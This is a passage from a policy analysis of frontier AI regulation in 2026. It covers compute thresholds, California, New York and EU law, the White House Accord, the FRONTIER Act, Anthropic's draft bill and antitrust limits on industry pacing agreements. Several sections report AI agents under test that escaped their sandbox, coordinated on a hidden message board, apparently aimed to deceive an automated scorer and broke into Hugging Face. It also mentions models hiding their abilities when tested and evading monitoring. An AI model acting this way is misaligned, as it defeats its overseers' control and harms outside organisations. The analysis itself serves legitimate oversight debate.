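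A lower threshold would help for only a limited time. Barnett cites a slower and a faster estimate of how quickly training methods improve. A tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of progress at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one. California's legislators partly foresaw this, writing in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The law directs a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

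### Alternatives to a compute threshold

Pretraining loss, the measure OpenAI has proposed for pacing, would be a poor substitute. Kaplan's main objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. IT之家 gives the figures he used for OpenAI's models, along with the models' scores on a general capability index that Anthropic uses internally.

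| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A law covering models with a loss below 0.89 would have applied to GPT-4.5 but not to o3, which was more capable. Developers could also respond to such a law by doing less pretraining and more reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that badly designed reinforcement learning can cause misalignment, so a limit on loss could encourage the riskier kind of training.

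He would combine several measures, including capability benchmarks, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and evidence on how much AI is speeding up research. These come closer to what regulators need to know. But a developer gets the results only after training and testing a model, and a model that recognises a test may hide its ability. A low compute threshold could solve part of this problem if it triggered only testing and incident reports, with stricter duties depending on the test results.

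### If a model under test breaks into another company

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The law required OpenAI, as a large developer, to explain publicly how it managed catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model would get around oversight. OpenAI also had to send the state periodic risk summaries. These summaries can include only what the company has noticed, and the people who saw warning signs in May and June had not recognised how serious they were.

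The intrusion may not have been a reportable incident. According to National Law Review, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, but nobody was hurt. Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls can also count, but SB 53 requires the deception to show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the agents apparently meant to deceive an automated scorer. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that in September the governor asked for proposals to add incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition. His request suggests that the law did not clearly cover them.

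A shorter reporting deadline would have made little difference, because OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, the day after it warned Hugging Face. Counting from that warning, a report would have been due by 23 July under New York's 72-hour rule, had that rule been in force, and by 4 August under California's 15-day rule. It would have been more useful to require a report after 27 June, when staff found the agents' message board. If the law had treated this escape from containment as an incident and required a report within 48 hours, the state would have known about it 12 days before the attack.

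EU law has a different gap. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it probably did not cover the research model that carried out most of the attack. A signatory's duties under the code begin during development, but only for models it intends to place on the market. GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, was a commercial product. If OpenAI's duties for that model extended to the test, OpenAI would have had five days under the code to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Commission could not yet impose fines in July.

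None of the three laws authorized an official to stop the test. An employee might have stopped it. SB 53 protects certain staff who disclose catastrophic dangers, but this helps only if employees see the danger and are willing to report it to the authorities. OpenAI's on-call staff had advised in June that the test could continue.

### If a developer publishes dangerous weights

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Under SB 53, a large developer would have to assess catastrophic risk according to its framework and publish a summary with the model. The law does not set a level of danger above which the developer must keep the weights private. If the framework permitted the release and the report was honest, the release would be lawful. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue would not have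 to publish a risk assessment, only basic information such as the model's intended uses. The RAISE Act takes the same approach.

Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that these laws reach any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state. That includes Moonshot in Beijing, if it meets the thresholds, though it would be hard to collect a fine from a company with no office or assets in California.

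The EU's rules are stricter. The AI Act exempts many open-source models from some of its paperwork, but not models with systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold. Signatories of the code may release a model only if they judge its risk acceptable. Otherwise they must reduce the risk or hold the model back. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require providers to restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers that refuse.

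These powers would help most between notification and release. The Commission does not approve models in advance, so it would have to notice the danger and act quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights six days before the Commission's new powers began, and a later withdrawal order could have removed only the official download.

Someone who later removes the model's refusals may have no legal duties. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a model normally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Casper estimates that removing refusals takes far less. The exemption is reasonable for a hospital that adapts a model to its own records, but it leaves the original developer's decision to release the model as almost the only point at which the law can intervene.

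### Enforcement so far

In February 2026 State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was too soon to judge the law, which had been in force for about a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in California's largest legal action over the intrusion. In the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

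CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta is suing for public nuisance and unfair competition, legal claims much older than SB 53. Bonta calls the attack one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from those practices, which could cost far more than $1 million. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

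The lawsuit gives some support to the view that ordinary law can deal with misaligned AI, because it relies on general duties to address an event that SB 53's definitions may not cover. But Bonta sued four months after the damage, and a court still has to decide what an AI developer's duties were. A specific rule could have made clear before the test that OpenAI had to monitor the agents and stop them if they escaped.

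New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August 2026, and by December it was still too early to tell how the Commission would use that power. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### California's proposed additions

In November a panel of experts convened by Newsom recommended a much stronger version of California's law. Under the proposals, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and use, and gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies would have 48 hours to report critical incidents and would have to disclose how much computing they use to automate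 AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The legislature would have to pass these proposals before they became binding.

Independent testing could correct one of SB 53's main weaknesses, its reliance on companies to assess themselves. Newsom has signed two laws that set up a framework for independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel some pressure to stay on good terms with companies so that the companies keep working with them. The panel suggests that officials could assign auditors instead of letting companies choose them.

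The panel would also let officials order an immediate shutdown given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the developer could challenge the order in court, and that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. Such an order could have prevented the July intrusion only if the state had known about the agents beforehand.

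### Cost, weak penalties and conflicting rules

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes lowering the compute threshold in a federal law to 10^25 operations. He argues that compliance costs would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The article puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure weakens that comparison, because some models that advanced the frontier needed less than a tenth as much. Lawmakers could also keep the $500 million revenue test for the expensive duties, as Anthropic's proposal does by applying only to large developers. Small companies would then have few new costs, but the test would miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

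The opposite complaint is that the American laws are too weak. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach", and Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed, had included outside audits. New York had planned penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a $3 million penalty is 0.006 percent of that revenue, while the EU's maximum would be 3 percent, or $1.5 billion.

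Penalties could add up across violations, and a lawsuit could damage a company's reputation just before it raises money. Even so, a $1 million fine is small compared with the profit from releasing a successful model a week early. The published frameworks may do more good than the fines, because prosecutors, customers and investors can point to the specific promise a company broke.

Companies have also complained that every state might write its own rules, and the Trump administration has tried to discourage state laws on AI. So far the state laws conflict less than companies feared. New York rewrote its law to follow California's, and Illinois used the same compute threshold in the law it passed in July 2026. Mondaq describes the three laws as a de facto national framework. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and wrote a single governance framework to meet all three. A company that reports within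 72 hours meets both reporting deadlines. The annual audits that Illinois requires add work but don't conflict with the other two laws.

State laws will be more likely to conflict if they move from requiring disclosure to setting technical standards. Two states could require incompatible tests, or one could order a company to shut down a model that hospitals in another depend on. A federal standard would prevent this, but it would reduce protection if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced. California's panel tries to limit the problem by having the state refer to national and international standards when it writes its own.

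## Voluntary commitments in the United States: the White House Accord

While the states passed laws, the federal government relied mostly on promises from AI companies. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a scheme for developers to show them new models early. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI), which commits them to internal checks and outside audits. Both arrangements are voluntary. Congress was considering bills that would bind companies but had passed none by early December.

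### The order of June 2026

Trump signed the order on 2 June, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. The order's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), has the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order gave officials 60 days to design the scheme and does not authorise them to require a licence.

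Trump had planned to sign a draft executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls the June version scaled back, but an editor's note to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May.

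The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's first round of access to Mythos left out these kinds of organisation. But the scheme has large gaps. It would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology, because the threshold depends on hacking ability. It would also not cover the research model that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

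Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, called the order an important step but said the government also needs the power to block dangerous releases (CGTN, 2026). The government soon used existing powers to do something similar. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Washington used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Export controls exist to regulate foreign trade and are an awkward way to decide whether a model is safe.

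The government kept the details of the voluntary scheme confidential. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish them. The groups accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that the public could not hold the government to account for a process it could not see, and that sharing the rules only with the largest companies put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them, but secrecy is much harder to justify for procedures such as how a developer applies and how long officials may take.

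### The Accord's four layers

The Accord's signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose AI business the White House lists under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) describes four layers of controls and audits.

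| Layer | What the company promises | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use | Dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or chemistry, and models that break into systems |
| Internal team | To check that the controls and monitoring work and that someone fixes any faults | Controls that fail or leave gaps |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Problems that staff miss or play down |
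| Independent board committee | To have directors receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | Warnings that managers ignore |

The first layer covers training as well as use, so it applies to models that no customer has seen. This would have mattered at OpenAI in July, because an internal team checking the company's monitoring might have noticed that it did not cover the tests from which the agents escaped. A board committee might have asked about the warning signs in May, if anyone had reported them. But auditors and directors usually work too slowly to stop an attack. Only two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the intrusion, so the first two layers would have had to provide most of the protection.

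The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Crowell & Moring warn that this could raise antitrust concerns, since customers have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", and the Accord says it may make sense "over time" to turn them into law.

### The timetable and the task force

The White House published the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December, after a meeting with the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then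 to review compliance.

These dates are useful because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the company has to hire the auditor a month before it has to have any standards for the auditor to apply. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, organized the meeting. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force with three other officials. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they answer to Trump and the White House chief of staff. According to Crowell & Moring, the task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the beginning of February. Emil Michael, one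 of the task force's leaders, wrote the memorandum that justified excluding Anthropic from the military's supply chain, so Anthropic may doubt that it will get an impartial hearing.

According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, nothing published when the task force began gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. Clayton has compared its work to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission developed risk models with the industry. The comparison is a good argument for cooperation but a poor one for voluntary rules, because those regulators can punish a bank that refuses to cooperate.

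### What the Accord leaves open

The Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's controls and then assesses them. A firm might also agree to examine so little that a favourable report means almost nothing, while customers take it as approval of the whole system. Desai would require auditors to have minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial relationships and undergo independent quality review. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter rules on who may audit could bring it business and keep out competitors. Her point about conflicts is still sound, and METR's Rif Saurous has made a similar one about the pressure on auditors to stay on good terms with companies.

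The standard is also uncertain, because each company is to set its own minimum internal standards. One might require monitoring of every test while another covers only its finished products, and both could receive a clean report. The regular meetings may produce a common standard, but the companies would be writing it for themselves.

Suppose an auditor finds, a week before a release, that the new model can get around its monitoring. Under the Accord, the auditor reports to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes the problem. But the directors might decide that the risk is acceptable or that a delay would lose the company too many customers. The Accord does not name an official who must see the finding, and it gives nobody outside the company the power to stop the release. The public might never learn about the finding. State and European laws would still apply, but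 they also have gaps.

### The case for self-policing

The administration argues mainly that the United States has to stay ahead of China. Trump tasked the Super Intelligence Force with keeping America in the lead and dismissed calls to slow development as the work of "negative forces", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) adds that he sees the industry as an engine of the American stock market. If regulation delayed American models by several months, Chinese companies could catch up without becoming any safer.

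Voluntary commitments can also be put in place faster than laws. The six companies promised in September to use outside auditors and are due to hire them by the end of December, while Congress has been debating federal AI laws for years. Voluntary commitments are also more flexible, because companies can change an internal standard as soon as they discover a new danger. Legal definitions can quickly become outdated, as the 10^26 threshold in state law shows.

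The argument about China is stronger against long waiting periods than against audits, which can often run alongside development. A company that audits itself voluntarily also bears a cost its American rivals can avoid, whereas a law would apply to every American company. A law can be flexible if it sets the aim and lets a regulator update the methods.

Critics doubt that companies will keep their promises when doing so becomes expensive. In Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that companies will not do enough about the risks unless someone changes their incentives. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful. Senator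 Elizabeth Warren points to Nvidia. Senators questioned its chief executive on 3 December about a scandal that raised fears of advanced chips reaching China. The Nvidia example is weaker evidence, because one company's conduct over exports shows little about how well another monitors its models.

The White House Accord has a precedent in the voluntary safety commitments that President Biden obtained from similar companies in July and September 2023. Three years later, AI agents being tested at several of those companies were getting into other organisations' systems. The earlier commitments may have done some good, but they did not make companies watch their most dangerous tests closely enough.

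### The FRONTIER Act

The main frontier AI bill before Congress in autumn 2026 was the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. This goes further than California's law, which lets each company write its own.

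The bill has three tiers. Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. A large developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending during the previous three years, would also need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework. For developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, a licensed "independent verification organisation" would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The verifier would see unredacted records, examine both internal use and released models, and report to the government at least every six months. It could lose its licence if the models it had verified proved inadequately protected.

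These provisions answer most of the questions the Accord leaves open. Their weak point is the standard for safeguards, which count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In a hypothetical case, a model expected to bring $100 billion in benefits could pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, because the expected loss would be $50 billion. The people who bear the loss may not be those who receive the benefits. The bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. This could attract more firms to the work, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for carelessness.

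Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threshold of harm is the same as in California's law. The act defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. The secretary might therefore be able to act on a serious danger that exists now even if the disaster could be months away, though a court would have to settle this.

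A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

OpenAI would probably have had to report the July intrusion under this bill if the model was above the compute threshold, because "loss of control" counts as an incident even when nobody is hurt. The deadline is 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. A report soon after staff found the agents' message board on 27 June could have reached officials well before the attack. It is less clear that officials could have stopped the test, because they would have needed to foresee catastrophic damage.

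The compute threshold is a more basic problem. The under secretary could raise it but not lower it. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 already fall below it, according to figures Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in December. A model below the threshold would be exempt from emergency orders no matter how dangerous it was. Congress could fix this by letting the under secretary lower the threshold as well as raise it, and designate models based on their abilities.

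Even if everything went to plan, the law would work much more slowly than the Accord. If it came into force on 1 January 2027, the detailed rules would be due by the end of June, and the first compliance audits by January 2028. Once the first verifier was licensed, the largest developers would have a year to hire one, so their assessments might not begin until mid-2028. The Accord could be useful in the meantime, and the new audits would give Congress some evidence about what a law should require.

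### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill was based on a framework the company had released in June. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, it would require safety frameworks, reports on new models and incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. It differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who checks the companies and who can stop a model.

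| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Need a government licence to assess the largest developers | Register with the Commerce Department |
| Who hires the evaluators | The developer | The developer |
| Dangers that justify stopping a model | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control |
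| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary, with court review later | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| State laws it would override | Those on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Much the same, and possibly state orders to suspend a model |

Mother Jones criticises Anthropic's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but the FRONTIER Act uses the same figures. The draft's lack of licensing for auditors is a better reason for concern. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Developers would still choose their verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, so licensing would not remove that pressure entirely, but a verifier could lose its licence for being lenient. Bullock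 calls Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" overall, and thinks it gives auditors better access to information and a more continuous role.

He also sees a respectable reason for having a judge decide whether to stop a model. A president who disliked a particular company could abuse an emergency power, and Anthropic had been in a legal battle with the administration since March. The FRONTIER Act would leave the company exposed to such abuse for any model above the compute threshold, because a court could not normally review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one. Losing a model for 45 days could be very costly when new generations arrive every month or two.

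But the draft would make it very difficult to halt a model even when the danger was real. Nathan Calvin, another critic whom thezvi quotes, says that officials would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would then have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm from leaving the model running. Judges can act quickly, but OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours. A better arrangement would let the secretary stop a model at once and require a judge to review the order within a few days.

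### State law

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would replace the main parts of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists all three laws as targets. The bill would preserve laws that apply to everyone, so California could probably still sue OpenAI for public nuisance. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a revision that would set minimum requirements and leave stricter state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text of the revision was not yet public at the end of November.

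Technology companies would prefer a single set of rules. Their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, of which those on frontier models are a small part.

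Anthropic's draft attracted more criticism on this point because the company had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Calvin reads the draft as also preventing states from suspending a model to protect their residents, which would rule out the shutdown power that California's expert panel proposed a month later. In thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, replies that Anthropic will revise the wording to make clear that states keep a role in shutdowns and in standards for evaluators. He adds that some members of Congress will not support a bill that leaves both federal and state regulation unconstrained. He may be right about the politics, but states would give up laws already in force in return for a weak federal power to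 stop dangerous models.

### Prospects in the new Congress

Senators have been discussing a separate bill. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that the bill might give developers a "duty of care" and let the commerce secretary demand proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Such a duty would be less likely to become outdated than a list of tests, but companies would not know exactly what it required until regulators or courts had applied it. The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

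Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a stricter plan in October. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the plan would have a federal agency write safety standards and require independent audits before a covered model's release. This would prevent companies from releasing a model before an auditor has finished, which the Accord allows, but it could delay releases if there were too few qualified auditors.

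Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame et al., 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Some Republicans also support rules for frontier AI, but Trump told foreign leaders that month that his administration opposed "any form of robust regulation". If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a binding law would need either Trump's signature or the support of about 40 Republicans across both houses.

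## Other aims of AI governance and the claim that safety is integral to them

Safety policy can help or hinder the other aims of AI governance, such as fair competition, decent work and people's rights. The sharpest conflict so far has been with competition law, because rivals who agree to slow down for safety may be breaking it.

### Slowing down together

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI development, four paying subscribers to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026) reports their argument that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, and that this reduces the value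 of a subscription. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own but object to rivals agreeing to do so.

Their evidence of an agreement is mostly public. It consists of Amodei's essay, the approving replies that Altman, Musk and Hassabis posted the same day, and a July statement in which senior employees of several companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. This evidence is thin. Musk committed to nothing in his reply, and Google released four models in about a month that autumn. American courts also generally protect rivals who jointly ask the government for a law. But Amodei's plan includes an agreement among companies to limit the rate of progress, which would be much easier to challenge in court.

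Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies, explains the antitrust risk. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, including price fixing and bare agreements to limit output, without examining their effects. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A promise by several companies to hold back more capable models could count as a limit on output.

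Such a promise may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. A court might likewise refuse to consider whether a slowdown would prevent a catastrophe.

Companies can share warnings with much less legal risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. By that reasoning, OpenAI could tell Anthropic how its agents escaped from their sandbox. Release dates, training budgets and the pace of development are more sensitive because companies compete on them.

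### An exemption or guidance

The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, and that Altman saw no need to wait for one before starting work. Companies have since approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

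Competition officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption for AI safety work. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, quoted by Mondaq, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning a way for leading companies to keep challengers out. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

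The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of a panel of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, because they lack both the remit and the expertise.

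Guidance is easier to correct than a statute but gives companies less protection. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells a company in advance whether the department intends to challenge its plans. Lent and Schwartz (2026), in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*, note that the department relaunched these letters in July and withdrew a 1987 letter the next month. Such a letter also doesn't bind private plaintiffs, so it could not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

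Competition policy therefore has to make some room for safety. Guidance is probably enough for sharing incident reports and testing methods. The agencies could include it in their guidelines on collaboration, which they are already revising, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A law would be a better way to set a common speed limit than an exemption. If Congress required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, the companies would not have to agree on a limit among themselves, and elected lawmakers would have chosen it.

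### What 272 experts expect by 2030

Competition is itself one of the dangers that worry AI experts most. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks, from discrimination and loss of privacy to weapons and misalignment. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

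For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations kept to existing practices, and once assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The highest level of harm, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy.

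| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe under existing practices | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing to release unsafe systems) | 16.6% | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | More than 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | More than 10% | 12% |

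Under existing practices, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic efforts, only five remained above 10 percent, though none fell below 5 percent.

Misuse ranks near the top, but barely above concentrated power. The 95 percent intervals for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1 to 27.5 percent) and for concentration of power (12.1 to 24.8 percent) largely overlap. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks and 23.5 percent included concentration of power. With pragmatic efforts, misuse, concentrated power and inequality are within about a percentage point of one another. Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the persistence of concentrated power to market structure, which is a matter for competition policy and labour protection and which a developer's safety team can do little about.

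The percentages are not very reliable. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks probably overlap, and they did not ask about the combined chance. The threshold is also uneven, because a single severe hurricane can cause $100 billion in damage, which is far less serious than a million deaths. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave chances of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, but for disasters that would kill around 800 million people.

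The choice of experts may also have raised the numbers, since people who study a danger tend to worry about it. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. Saeri and colleagues did not define "pragmatic" efforts, so two experts may have imagined quite different policies. The study is reasonable evidence that specialists take several kinds of harm about equally seriously. It does not show which policies would reduce those harms, because the experts were not asked about this.

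### Harm to chatbot users now

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. According to the Indian Express, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others who work on AI ethics opposed it because they thought it ignored present misuse and concentrated on hypothetical threats. Legislators and regulators have limited time, and they don't need forecasts to identify harm that has already happened.

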